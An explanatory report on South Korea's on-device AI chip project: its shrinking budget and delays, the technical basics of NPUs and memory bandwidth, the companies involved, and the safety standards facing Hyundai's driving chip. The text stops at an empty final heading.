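# South Korea's on-device AI chip project

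## What on-device AI chips are and why South Korea wants its own

On 11 February 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources announced a five-year project to develop about ten artificial intelligence (AI) chips for self-driving cars, home appliances, humanoid robots and similar products. Its full name is the K-On-Device AI Semiconductor Technology Development Project. The government and private companies planned to put in 1 trillion won, about $688 million at the time, and start work in March, according to IANS's *S. Korea to launch $687 million project to develop on-device AI semiconductors* (2026). The budget later fell to 800.23 billion won, according to Wang's *South Korea finalizes US$520 million on-device AI chip budget amid industry doubts* (2026), and the start slipped by several months.

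### Running a model inside the product

An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called parameters. Training fixes these numbers, and running the model means combining them with new input, such as a camera frame or a question. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a server in a distant data centre usually does that arithmetic. In on-device AI, a chip inside the product does it. The industry ministry's November 2026 roadmap is based on the same distinction between processing data on the device and sending it to an outside server, as 박 (2026) explains in *정부, 국산 AI반도체 개발 속도…삼성 2나노 공정 지원*.

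The clearest reason to run AI on the device is delay. If data takes 100 milliseconds to travel to a server and back, a car at 100 km/h moves about 2.8 metres before it can react, not counting the server's computing time. Three researchers at ETRI, a state-funded electronics institute, write in *지각 특화 AI 반도체 투자 타당성 검토* that a self-driving car's failure to judge and act within 100 milliseconds leads directly to a safety problem (이, 박 and 이, 2025). The network trip alone would use up that time. A good mobile connection is often faster, but a braking system also has to work on a bad connection and in tunnels with no connection.

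The amount of data is a second obstacle for cars. The ETRI researchers estimate that a vehicle that combines data from several kinds of sensor, as Waymo's robotaxis do, generates at least 10 gigabytes a second. A mobile link that uploads 100 megabits a second carries about one eight-hundredth of that. Compression would narrow the gap, but not nearly enough to send everything.

A refrigerator has no such deadline, so the case for on-device AI in the home rests more on privacy and working offline. If the chip can recognise a voice or a face on its own, the recording doesn't have to leave the appliance. 이 and colleagues describe chips that extract the information a system needs and avoid storing unnecessary raw data. Local processing doesn't guarantee this design choice, because a manufacturer can still have the appliance upload the recordings or the chip's results.

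Running AI on the device saves the energy needed to send data to a server, but the product must then supply the energy for the arithmetic, often from a battery, and get rid of the heat. *K-팹리스 일병 구하기* (2025), a survey of Korean chip designers by the accounting firm Samil PwC, lists REBEL-Quad, a data-centre chip from the Korean company Rebellions, at about 350 watts. It lists two Korean chips for devices, DeepX's DX-M1 and Mobilint's REGULUS, at about 5 and 3 watts. With so little power, a device can only run a much smaller model than a data centre can, and many products will continue to send harder questions to a server.

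### What an NPU does

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication and addition. Each artificial neuron multiplies every number it receives by a parameter and adds up the results. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs almost 17 million of these multiply-and-add steps, and a model has many layers. A neural processing unit, or NPU, is a processor that consists largely of small circuits built for these steps, with thousands working at the same time.

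The NPU also works at low precision. Scientific software commonly stores a number in 32 or 64 bits. A trained neural network's parameters can usually be rounded to 8 bits, and often to 4, with a modest loss of accuracy that engineers have to measure for each model. An 8-bit multiplier uses far less silicon and energy than a 32-bit one, so many more fit on the chip. Samil PwC describes the NPU as less versatile than a GPU, the graphics processor that most AI data centres use, but more power-efficient.

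An NPU can't run a product alone, because other hardware has to operate the camera, run the operating system and determine how to use the NPU's output. In most phones and many cars, the NPU is therefore one block in a system on a chip (SoC), which puts general-purpose processors, graphics, memory control and external connections on one piece of silicon. These blocks typically share the same external memory and compete for access to it. Manufacturers can instead add a separate NPU chip next to an existing main processor. This lets them add AI without redesigning the whole product, but adds another component and another data link.

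### Why memory speed often matters more than operations per second

Chip companies advertise NPUs in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. For a model that produces language, this number can be close to irrelevant.

Take a model with 3 billion parameters, a plausible size for an appliance that holds a conversation. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 1.5 gigabytes. That is far too much for the small, fast memory inside the NPU, so they sit in separate memory chips. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for every token the NPU has to read essentially all the parameters again. If the memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second, the ceiling is

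60 GB per second ÷ 1.5 GB per token = 40 tokens per second.

The arithmetic is light by comparison. One multiplication and one addition per parameter come to 6 billion operations per token, or 0.24 trillion operations a second at 40 tokens per second. An NPU with an advertised 20 TOPS would use a little over 1% of its capacity and spend the rest of its time waiting for data from memory. Faster memory or a smaller model would speed up generation, but doubling the TOPS would not.

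Korean chips span a wide range. The memory speeds and power figures below come from Samil PwC, and the last column is each memory speed divided by 1.5 gigabytes.

| Chip | Company | Main use | Power | Memory speed | Ceiling for the 1.5 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIES | Mobilint | Devices | 25 W | 66 GB/s | 44 tokens/s |
| ATOM | Rebellions | Data centres | 60–130 W | 256 GB/s | 171 tokens/s |
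| Renegade | FuriosaAI | Data centres | 150 W | 1,500 GB/s | 1,000 tokens/s |
| REBEL-Quad | Rebellions | Data centres | about 350 W | 4,800 GB/s | 3,200 tokens/s |

The two fastest chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and have a very wide connection to it. HBM is expensive and hard to cool, so it is poorly suited to a vacuum cleaner. ARIES uses the low-power memory found in phones.

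The limit is strictest when a chip is generating one answer for one user. A data centre can read the parameters once and apply them to dozens of customers' questions together, but a robot with a single owner gains little from this. Some newer models need only part of their parameters for each token, and some software drafts several tokens with little computation and checks them in one pass. Both raise the limit. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of parameters all over a picture, so they do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they read. The advertised TOPS are therefore more informative for a chip that handles a car's cameras than for one in a talking refrigerator.

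### Who makes such a chip

Memory companies such as Samsung and SK hynix design and manufacture their own products. Other kinds of chip usually pass through several firms.

In the project, the chain begins with the buyer company, which makes the car or appliance. According to 박, buyer companies are to state at the start of development what performance and specifications they need, and to provide a setting for testing the chip in a real product. A fabless company, meaning one that owns no factory, or fab, then designs the chip. Nvidia and Qualcomm are well-known fabless companies. For standard parts, such as a processor core or the circuit that connects to memory, the designer licenses ready-made blocks, called design IP, from specialist suppliers. The fees are a heavy burden for a small company.

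A design house then turns the design into a physical layout that suits a particular factory's equipment, and manages production for its client. In the first half of 2026, Samsung's five Korean design-house partners had sales equal to 70% of their 2025 total, according to *삼성 파운드리 훈풍 타고…국내 DSP 5곳, 반년만에 작년 매출 70% 채웠다* (전, 2026). Fabless companies are also handing more of the layout work to design houses, according to *'HW' 짐 벗은 팹리스…미래 승부처는 'SW'* (전, 2026).

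The foundry comes last, manufacturing chips that other firms have designed. Taiwan's TSMC had 70.2% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung, in second place, had 7.7%, according to figures reproduced by Samil PwC.

Foundries name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, billionths of a metre. The number once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, but today it is a label for a generation. On a typical "5-nanometre" chip the gates sit about 50 nanometres apart, and one foundry's 5-nanometre process differs from another's. A smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy for each operation, but much higher design and manufacturing costs. The newest generation is "2-nanometre", and Samsung has offered Korean designers prototype production on processes from 2 to 28 nanometres.

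Many device chips do not need the newest manufacturing process. ARIES is a 14-nanometre chip and REGULUS is a 12-nanometre one. A finer process does not by itself speed up external memory, so moving ARIES to 2 nanometres would cut its power consumption but would not raise its ceiling of 44 tokens a second unless Mobilint also gave it a faster memory connection.

### Strong in memory, weak in design

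South Korea has an enormous chip industry, but most of it is memory. Chip exports reached a record $173.4 billion in 2025 and an estimated $110.4 billion in the first four months of 2026, according to *South Korea AI Semiconductor*, a market note from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Korean companies held 63% of the world memory market in 2024 but only 3% of the market for other chips, which made up 76% of chip sales, according to a Samil PwC report.

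South Korea's share of the fabless business alone is commonly put at about 1%, but the origin of that figure is hard to trace. 전자신문's *[ET단상] 한국 팹리스와 추론용 AI 반도체* (2026), an opinion column from November 2026, gives it, as the Samil PwC survey did a year earlier. Samil PwC presented it alongside a breakdown of 2024 revenue that gives the United States 70%, Taiwan 14%, China 12% and all other countries, including South Korea, 4%. The survey credits that breakdown only to "industry data".

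The 1% figure plausibly comes from IC Insights, a market-research firm that sorted chip sales by where each company is headquartered. *Chinese Companies Hold Only 4% of Global IC Marketshare* (IC Insights, 2022) gives American companies 68% of fabless sales in 2021 and South Korean companies 22% of the whole chip market. The trade paper DIGITIMES, reporting the same data, described Korea's presence in the fabless segment as "extremely weak". That is compatible with 1% but doesn't prove that the figure came from IC Insights. It is safer to say that Korea's fabless share was below 4% in 2024, and probably far below.

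Other figures in the Korean press cover the wider market for system semiconductors, which are roughly all chips other than memory, including those Samsung designs for itself. Kim Kyung-ho, chairman of the Korea Fabless Industry Association, put South Korea's share at around 2% in April 2026, in a column by Kang (2026), in *[Teheran-ro] The Fabless Industry Faces Cold Winds*. Kim Yong-seok, a professor at Gachon University, put it at 1–3% in Financial News' *China, with over 3,000 fabless companies... Must counter with a smart minority* (2026).

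The seven leading Korean start-ups listed by Samil PwC, most of which make AI chips, had combined sales of about 33 billion won ($24 million) in 2024. By the middle of that year, Nvidia was taking in that much every two hours. The world's ten largest fabless companies increased their revenue by 73% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *2분기 팹리스 톱10 매출 73% 급증…AMD, 퀄컴 제치고 첫 3위* (전, 2026), so a Korean company could have grown by half in that time and still lost share.

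South Korea's strength in memory hasn't solved the problems of its chip designers, even though many AI chips are short of memory. 전 (2026), in *[기자수첩] '메모리 최강국'이라더니... HBM 구경도 못 하는 K-팹리스의 역설* writes that Korean fabless companies complain that they struggle to obtain memory chips at all, although the country's firms dominate HBM.

### The case for a Korean chip

The industry ministry says it wants to reduce dependence on foreign AI chipmakers. The minister, Kim Jung-kwan, met Korean chip companies on the day of the announcement. Attendees feared that the growing dominance of global firms would leave them no room to grow, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Junggwan* (2026). Kim called semiconductors "a core strategic asset" for both industry and national security.

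A Korean design would remove only some of that dependence. The International Trade Administration presents the project to American firms as a chance to sell design software and design IP, among other things. TSMC manufactures the Renegade chip for FuriosaAI, which hosted the minister. Korea would gain control over which functions go into the chip, who may buy it and how long it stays in production. That control is valuable to a carmaker that must supply spare parts for many years.

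The government also saw an opening in the market. In May 2025 Ahn Deok-geun, then industry minister, said Intel had led in PCs, Apple in mobile and Nvidia in generative AI, but in physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the real world through machines, "the market is waiting for a new leader", 메트로신문 reported. 이 and colleagues at ETRI, however, describe on-device AI as already highly concentrated, with established companies using patents and hardware standards to protect closed systems. They see an opening instead for a separate chip between the sensors and the main processor. Their report argues for public investment in that chip, so they have a reason to call the neighbouring market full. But Ahn's view still looks optimistic, because Nvidia already sells a computer for robots, Jetson Thor.

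A better argument for Korea making its own chips is that it has large potential customers at home. Hyundai Motor, LG Electronics and Samsung make huge numbers of cars and appliances, and all three belong to the M.AX Alliance, the ministry's group of about 1,000 companies and institutes for bringing AI into manufacturing. So far they have done little for local chip designers. Korean system chips have made poor headway because large corporations don't use fabless companies' products, Kim Yong-seok told Financial News. Product makers have good reason to prefer chips already proven in use, but a new chip can't build that record until somebody buys it. DeepX, for example, has started slowly. It began mass production of the DX-M1 in August 2025 and has since signed contracts in eight countries, including South Korea, worth $9 million in total, Digital Today (2026) reported.

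## How the plan went from 1 trillion to 800 billion won

The industry ministry tried to solve the lack of customers by recruiting them first. At a forum in Seoul on 20 May 2025, it signed memorandums of understanding with Korean chip designers and five manufacturers: Hyundai Motor, LG Electronics, the robot-arm maker Doosan Robotics, the tractor maker Daedong and the military aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI). Over the previous six months the ministry had received 193 requests for technology, according to Metro Seoul's *Leading the Era of Physical AI*. The ministry picked four industries (cars, home appliances and connected devices, machinery and robots, and defence) and narrowed the requests to six development projects.

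Metro Seoul describes four of the six chips: one for self-driving cars that keeps working on an unstable connection, one that adjusts a home's lighting, temperature and humidity to suit the family living there, one for humanoid robots, and one for military drones that can make decisions and carry out strikes without a communication link. The other two were probably for Doosan's robot arms and Daedong's farm machines, since both companies signed and each now has a chip in the plan.

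The project was already priced at 1 trillion won, and the ministry wanted state funding to start in 2026. Two weeks after the forum, South Korea elected a new president, Lee Jae-myung. His government replaced Ahn Deok-geun with Kim Jung-kwan as industry minister and kept the project.

### The M.AX Alliance

The new government made the project part of the larger M.AX Alliance, which aims to make South Korea the world leader in manufacturing with AI by 2030. M.AX is short for "manufacturing AX", and AX is Korean shorthand for AI transformation. The alliance has branches for AI chips, self-driving cars, AI appliances, humanoid robots and defence. The chip branch held its first event, a forum in Seongnam, near Seoul, in September 2025 (장, 2025, *산업부, K-온디바이스 AI반도체 생태계 구축 위한 포럼 개최*).

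About 150 people came to the forum. DeepX, Mobilint and FuriosaAI demonstrated their technology, and the ministry signed another memorandum, this time with foundries and design-IP companies as well as designers and buyers. The buyers were to share data and help test the chips in the field. The foundries and IP companies were to help the project's teams produce prototypes on time and at a reasonable price. The duties 장 lists don't include a promise to buy chips. The forum also had a target of ten on-device AI chips by 2030, which the ministry has kept ever since.

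### Skipping the feasibility study

South Korea normally puts a large state project through a preliminary feasibility study before funding it. The long-standing threshold is a total cost of 50 billion won with at least 30 billion from the state, and this project was far above it. For a research programme, outside evaluators assess whether the technical plan can reach its goals, whether it fits government policy without duplicating other programmes, and whether the likely benefits justify the cost. A study commonly takes six months or more and can lead to a much smaller budget. The budget for K-Cloud, a programme for Korean data-centre chips, fell from 940.5 billion won to 403.1 billion in its study, according to Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy*.

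The industry ministry was already applying for an exemption in May 2025, and it got one. The 2026 budget, which the National Assembly passed on 2 December 2025, contained 20 new projects exempted from the study, 14 of them related to AI, according to Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble*. The on-device chip project was one of the 14. Its total budget was then 997.3 billion won, including 185 billion for 2026. The ministry's announcements rounded the total up to 1 trillion.

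Bizhankook objects that most of the exempted AI projects lacked detailed business plans or surveys of demand. The complaint about demand fits this project poorly, because it had 193 technology requests and five named buyers, more than many research programmes start with. But a request shows only that a company would like a chip if someone else helps pay for it. In a feasibility study, the ministry would have faced questions about how many chips the buyers would take, and at what price, when they could order from Nvidia or Qualcomm instead.

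The government ordinarily still has reviewers check an exempted project's plan and cost, but they no longer consider whether the state should do the project at all.

### The missed start

The ministry planned to call for bids in January 2026. According to 전's *K-온디바이스 AI 과제, 최종 컨소시엄 확정…모빌린트·하이퍼엑셀 '두각'* (2026), it postponed the call until March. The March start it announced on 11 February therefore seems to have been a postponement already. The announcement also included promises of a special account of 2 trillion won for semiconductors by the end of the year and an investment fund for fabless companies, according to MLex's *South Korea promises stronger support for domestic AI semiconductor development* (2026). March passed without a call for bids, and the companies had no new date to plan for.

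전 blames a budget dispute between ministries, without naming them or explaining what they disagreed about. The industry ministry was presumably on one side, since the project is its own. The other side may have been the budget authorities, who have a say in any multi-year total, or the Ministry of Science and ICT, which funds its own AI projects, though all of this is guesswork. The National Assembly had approved money for 2026 before the dispute began, so the project did not stall because it lacked a first-year budget. Its total fell by a fifth before the ministry could go ahead, which suggests that the dispute was at least partly about the overall size.

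The companies hoping to take part kept staff and development capacity free for work that had no start date, a person in the industry told 전 of ZDNet Korea. On 27 May the outlet ran a headline about the frustration of being open for business with nothing to do. 전 doesn't estimate what the waiting cost, but it must have been hardest on the start-ups, whose sales are small. Engineers they held back for the state project couldn't work on chips for paying customers, but a start-up that gave its engineers other work risked not having enough of them when the call came.

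The exemption from the feasibility study was meant to save time, but the delay lasted about as long as a study would have and did not give the ministry an independent judgement of the project's worth.

### Who pays the 800 billion won

On 2 June 2026 the ministry announced the final budget, 800.23 billion won for 2026 to 2030, as 장 (2026), in *'K-온디바이스' 키울 국책사업 다음달 착수…예산 8000억원 규모*, reported. The state's part is 511.11 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Chip Design to Production* (2026). That is 64% of the total and leaves

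800.23 − 511.11 = 289.12 billion won

for companies to find. Measured against the 997.3 billion won in the December budget, the cut was 197 billion won, or 20%.

It is less clear which companies will pay the 289 billion won. 전 writes that the buyer companies will cover it, while TechNews' *韓國拍板 8 千億韓圜車載 AI 晶片計畫，預算縮水業界憂商用前景* (2026) refers to the participating companies in general. Hyundai can afford this far more easily than a start-up with a few billion won in sales. The companies will probably not pay it all in cash, since Korean state research programmes usually let them contribute much of their share as staff time and equipment.

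장 gives no reason for the cut. It could have come from a routine cost review or a bargain between the ministries. The budget pays for the chips, the modules that hold them, and the software that runs on them. Split evenly over ten outputs, it comes to about 80 billion won each.

Companies worried about the size of the budget, and TechNews reported that they also doubted the chips' commercial prospects. When Kim Jung-kwan announced the final figure, he promised help with field tests, mass production, finance and regulation so that the chips would end up in finished cars and other products.

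### Why the dollar figures differ

English-language reports put the project's budget at between $520 million and $695 million. Both the budget and the exchange rate changed between February and June 2026, and some reports reflect only one of these changes. Herald Business' *MOU signed at M.AX AI semiconductor assembly; Samsung foundry among 11 participants* (2026) gives the final budget as about $526 million, slightly more than Wang's figure. Dividing each budget in won by its dollar equivalent gives the exchange rate used.

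| Source | Budget | In dollars | Won per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLex | 1 trillion won | $695 million | 1,439 |
| IANS | 1 trillion won | $687.8 million | 1,454 |
| International Trade Administration | probably 1 trillion won | $664 million | 1,506 |
| Herald Business | 800 billion won | $526 million | 1,521 |
| Wang | 800.23 billion won | $520 million | 1,539 |

The $664 million figure comes from an International Trade Administration market note that includes export figures up to April 2026. It is very unlikely to be a conversion of the final 800 billion won budget, because that would imply an exchange rate of only about 1,205 won to the dollar. Converting 1 trillion won to $664 million implies a rate between those of February and June, which is consistent with the agency having written the note in the spring, before the cut.

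The project's budget fell by nearly a quarter in dollar terms, from the $687.8 million reported by IANS to the $526 million reported by Herald Business. At the June exchange rate, the original 1 trillion won would have been worth about $657 million, so the weaker won accounts for about $30 million of the fall and the budget cut for about $131 million.

A weak won reduces how much design IP and software a Korean chip designer can buy with its grant. Chip designers license much of their design IP and nearly all their design software from foreign companies such as Arm, Synopsys and Cadence, which typically charge in dollars.

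### From the call for bids to the first money

The ministry held an information session for bidders in mid-June, at a meeting of the alliance's chip branch. Later that month it was seeking teams for the appliance chips, with about 90 billion won over 54 months, according to 김 (2026), *'스스로 생각하는 냉장고·청소기' 만든다 …정부, 국산 칩에 900억 승부수*. The project, originally planned for five years, would now last four and a half. The ministry wanted work to start in July 2026, so it would end in December 2030.

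KAI was the first buyer company identified as a winner. OECD's *South Korea Develops Domestic AI Semiconductors for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 31 July, describes KAI as leading a five-year, 95.3 billion won effort to develop chips and control systems for military drones and satellites. This is almost certainly the defence part of the project. That amount and the 90 billion won for appliances leave most of the budget for the car chip, the three robot chips and the design IP.

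On 31 August, almost six months after the announced March start, 전 reported that the matching of buyers with chip designers and design houses was final and that the start-up Mobilint was in four of the teams.

By the end of August, the ministry had paid out none of its 166.55 billion won budget for the project in 2026, according to Edaily's *“AI 하루 늦으면 한 세대 뒤처진다더니”…1666억 AI반도체 R&D 8개월째 ‘0원’* (2026). Edaily's budget figure is a tenth lower than the 185 billion won that Bizhankook reported in December. If all 166.55 billion is state money, it is about a third of the state's planned contribution over the whole period. The ministry could still pay out the money before the end of December, but the teams could not do a year's design work in four months.

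Later reports, including 장 (2026), *K-온디바이스, 2030년까지 자율주행 AI칩 등 10종 개발*, nevertheless date the project's start to June 2026. The ministry called for bids that month, and funded work on a chip could not have begun before the teams were in place.

### Eight chips and two design blocks

The ministry presented its roadmap on 12 November 2026, at another meeting of the alliance's chip branch in Seoul. It also set up a committee to oversee the project and announced that Samsung would give the project's prototypes priority in its foundry. 장 lists the roadmap's ten outputs. The right-hand column shows the manufacturer behind each.

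| Output | Number | Buyer company |
|---|---|---|
| Chip for self-driving cars | 1 | Hyundai Motor |
| Chips for smart appliances | 3 | LG Electronics |
| Chip for collaborative robots, which work next to people | 1 | Doosan Robotics |
| Chip for humanoid robots | 1 | LG Electronics |
| Chip for farm robots | 1 | Daedong |
| Chip for drones | 1 | KAI |
| Design IP for an advanced manufacturing process | 1 | – |
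| Design IP for extreme environments | 1 | – |

The "ten chips" in the ministry's announcements are therefore eight chips and two pieces of design IP, which is how 박 counts them. The two design blocks may be useful, since a Korean block for an advanced process could replace one that small designers now license from abroad. But neither will put Korean AI into a product unless somebody builds it into a chip.

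The ministry was already using the number ten in September 2025, when the budget was still 1 trillion won, and it may have counted design IP among the ten from the beginning. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the budget cut turned two chips into two cheaper design blocks.

The International Trade Administration gives 2028 as the target for prototypes and 2030 for all ten outputs, and the November roadmap also keeps the 2030 deadline. The ministry has brought forward the planned manufacture of one of the appliance chips by more than a year.

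## The self-driving car chip for Hyundai Motor

The chip for Hyundai Motor is probably the hardest of the eight to make. It has to run large neural networks on video from several cameras, produce a result within about a tenth of a second every time, and last as long as the car.

### From camera to brake

Hyundai's own driving software, Atria AI, gives an idea of the input. Its test car senses the road with eight cameras and one radar, according to 김 (2026), in *현대차 자율주행 '아트리아 AI' 공개…2029년 양산 적용*. Suppose each camera has 8 million pixels and takes 30 pictures a second at 12 bits (1.5 bytes) per pixel, which is plausible for a new car. The cameras then produce

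8 × 8 million × 30 × 1.5 bytes ≈ 2.9 GB per second.

A driving chip typically handles this data in five steps:

1. Image-processing circuits turn the raw camera readings into usable pictures, correct for glare and darkness, and match them in time with the radar data. The radar adds distance and speed, which cameras measure less well.
2. The NPU recognises lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and usually combines all the views into one map of the surroundings as seen from above.
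3. The software predicts where each moving object could be over the next few seconds. A cyclist behind a parked van may wait or swing out, so it keeps several possible paths and gives each a probability.
4. It compares possible paths for the car itself and picks one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable.
5. The chip turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking commands for the separate controllers that operate those parts. A simpler, independent check can block a command that would obviously cause a crash.

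Atria AI is an "end-to-end" system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Steps 2 to 4 happen largely inside the network, where they are harder for engineers to inspect, but the time limit stays the same.

A new set of pictures arrives every 33 milliseconds. The chip can start on one set before it has finished the last, but each set has to get through all five steps within a time limit, which ETRI set at 100 milliseconds. A low average time isn't enough, because a chip that normally takes 50 milliseconds but needs 300 for one set in a thousand would be late about every 33 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 8 metres during each late calculation. Designers therefore reserve memory capacity for the driving software so that other parts of the system, such as the dashboard display, can't delay it.

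### Driver assistance or self-driving?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Car, but the driver must take over on request |
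| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Car |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Car |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and self-driving in the strict sense begins at Level 3. Carmakers also advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which SAE doesn't define. Cars with these labels can do more than other Level 2 cars, such as steer through city traffic while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver is still responsible.

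The ministry's roadmap lists a chip for self-driving cars. Industry sources call it a driver-assistance chip for Hyundai's premium brand, Genesis, according to 전 (2026), in *[단독] LX세미콘, 현대차 공급망 합류…제네시스향 차세대 ADAS칩 개발 협력*. The sources are very probably right, and the chip is most likely for the upper end of Level 2.

Hyundai intends to sell Level 2+ cars with Nvidia's computer and software in the first half of 2028 and Level 2++ cars later that year, according to 김 (2026) in *2028년 엔비디아, 2029년 자체 '아트리아 AI'…현대차그룹, 자율주행 '투트랙' 양산 속도전*. Cars with Atria AI, also at Level 2++, are to follow in the second half of 2029, according to 최 (2026) in *"자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'*. Hyundai's joint venture Motional is working with Nvidia on Level 4 robotaxis. South Korea was the first country to adopt a Level 3 safety standard, according to the transport ministry (국토교통부, 2026) in *자율주행 실증도시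 추진방안*, so the law does not keep Hyundai at Level 2.

The two labels conflict less than they seem to. Hyundai presented all these Level 2 plans at what it called a self-driving media day, and the industry ministry's roadmap uses "self-driving" just as loosely.

The chip's design depends on the car's level of automation. In a Level 2 car the driver is the backup, so a failing chip mainly has to detect its own fault, warn the driver and hand over control safely. A Level 4 car needs a second system that can stop it without a driver.

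### Hyundai's search for a designer

전 reported in August 2026 that Hyundai had struggled to find a suitable fabless company and had begun moving towards designing the chip in-house. It ended up with three partners. HyperAccel, an AI chip start-up, designs the NPU. LX Semicon, South Korea's largest fabless company, is responsible for the SoC around it. Gaonchips, one of Samsung's design-house partners, is involved from start to finish because it has the most experience of the three with car chips. Hyundai leads the team, as 장 says buyer companies do throughout the project.

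LX Semicon's size seems to have mattered a lot. A person in the industry told 전 that Hyundai preferred a fairly large fabless company and that LX Semicon would also manage mass production. This preference makes sense for a carmaker, which may need replacement chips 15 years after launch and a supplier to share the cost of a recall. LX Semicon declined to confirm the arrangement. 전's report appeared on 4 June, before the ministry's information session for bidders, so Hyundai had apparently picked its main partner before the competition began.

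Hyundai is still pursuing its own chip design. Since 2025, it and its sister company Kia have run their own process for developing car SoCs. The testing company TÜV Rheinland certified in November 2026 that the process meets international safety standards, according to *차량용 반도체 개발 기준 직접 세운 현대차·기아, 설계부터 검증까지 국제 인증받았다* (함, 2026). The certificate covers the process, not any particular chip. Hyundai and Kia plan to use the process for all their car-chip development, which should help Hyundai supervise its three partners now and could help it manage without them later.

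The car chip is also older than the project. An unnamed industry source told 전 that development of the driver-assistance chip had been held up since before the state programme, and that Hyundai had always meant to start production in 2030, on Samsung's 5-nanometre process. This is good evidence that Hyundai wants the chip. Hyundai could afford to develop it alone, so the state is probably paying to influence its choice of partners. Without the subsidy, Hyundai might have kept the work in-house or bought a finished foreign chip, and LX Semicon and HyperAccel would have learned nothing from it.

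### A motor controller and a language-model chip

LX Semicon is best known for display driver chips, which control the pixels of a screen, according to The Investor. It has one car chip in production, the LX61101, a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip) for electric motors. Among other things, the chip detects when a closing window has trapped something and lowers the window again. The LX61101 is the first Korean microcontroller in Hyundai and Kia cars, according to 권 (2026), *LX세미콘, 현대차·기아에 첫 국산 MCU 공급…3년 개발 끝 양산*.

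The LX61101 shows that LX Semicon can get a chip through a carmaker's checks, but it is very weak evidence that the company can design a driving SoC. The LX61101's processor core runs at 40 megahertz, while a driving SoC needs several cores running at gigahertz speeds, an NPU, image processors and very fast memory connections, all sharing data without delaying one another.

Joo-Young Kim founded HyperAccel in 2023 to build processors that only run language models, according to AI Infra Summit's trade-show profile, *HyperAccel*. The company's chip, which it calls an LPU, is made on Samsung's 4-nanometre process and uses low-power memory instead of HBM. HyperAccel says the LPU uses about 90% of its memory's rated speed, compared with 50 to 60% for ordinary GPUs. At those rates, the 1.5-gigabyte model and 60 GB/s memory in the earlier example would produce 36 tokens a second instead of 20 to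 24.

This skill is valuable, but today's driving software needs it less than a chatbot does, because image recognition depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. HyperAccel would have to give the NPU much more arithmetic capacity, relative to its memory speed, than a language-model chip needs.

Hyundai's future software may suit HyperAccel better. Its software company 42dot has started work on vision-language-action models, which add a stage of reasoning in language between seeing and driving, 최 reports. Such a model might reason that a ball rolling into the road means a child could follow. If it writes its reasoning one token at a time, memory speed becomes the bottleneck again. To write 20 tokens in 100 milliseconds, a 1.5-gigabyte model has to read its parameters 20 times, which takes

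20 × 1.5 GB ÷ 0.1 s = 300 GB per second.

At 90% efficiency the car would need memory rated at 333 GB/s, and at 55% it would need 545 GB/s. Both figures would fall if the reasoning ran more slowly in the background while a faster network drove the car. Hyundai is developing end-to-end and vision-language-action models side by side, so the NPU will probably have to run both kinds well.

Neither company's earlier products come close to a complete driving chip, so Gaonchips' experience is unusually important. As a design house, Gaonchips can catch many layout mistakes, but it can't easily fix an NPU with too few multipliers or an SoC whose blocks interfere with each other.

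### What a car chip has to survive

A driving chip needs built-in protection in case it freezes on a motorway. The main standard for this is ISO 26262, which covers functional safety. Engineers first rate each possible malfunction from A to D, with D the highest, based on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Unwanted full braking at high speed would rank near the top.

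For a D-rated danger, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. A million cars, each driven 500 hours a year, would then have at most about five such failures a year. The target covers all the hardware involved, from sensor to brake, so the chip can account for only some of those failures. The hardware must also detect or neutralise at least 99% of the single faults that could cause the danger, compared with 90% for a B-rated danger.

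Chip designers meet these targets with extra circuitry. Two processor cores can do the same calculation and compare results, memory can store extra bits that reveal errors, and the chip can test itself at start-up and while the car is being driven. Duplicating a whole NPU would be very expensive, so many driving chips meet only level B in their main part and add a small, separate D-rated section to monitor it.

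ISO 26262 also covers how people work. When TÜV Rheinland checked Hyundai and Kia, it looked at who was responsible for what, how engineers approved design changes, and whether the original safety requirements carried through to the final product. HyperAccel has to keep records of this work as it designs the NPU, because they are hard to add at the end. *자동차용 반도체 및 모듈 기능안전 기업지원 수혜기업 모집 공고* (2026), a notice from the Korean automotive research institute 한국자동차연구원, offers Korean car-chip designers safety assessments and help with improvements.

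All of this concerns faults in the electronics and in their development. A chip can work correctly while the neural network running on it mistakes a white lorry for the sky. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of danger, and Hyundai's software engineers do most of the work to address it.

The car industry uses a set of stress tests called AEC-Q100 to check how chips withstand heat and aging. Phone makers typically recommend using a phone at 0 to 35 °C, but a common AEC-Q100 grade requires a chip to work from −40 to 105 °C, and stricter grades apply to hotter places in the car. In one of the tests, 77 chips from each of three production batches run at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none may fail.

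Six weeks can stand in for many years because heat speeds up ageing. Engineers commonly estimate the speed-up as

exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the chip's normal temperature in kelvin, T₂ is the test temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to set off a given kind of wear. With the often-used value of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages 8.6 times as fast as one at 87 °C. The 1,000 hours then correspond to 8,600 hours on the road, or 17 years at 500 hours a year. A failure can send the designers back to change the chip and wait months for the foundry to make new ones.

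### Can it be ready by 2030?

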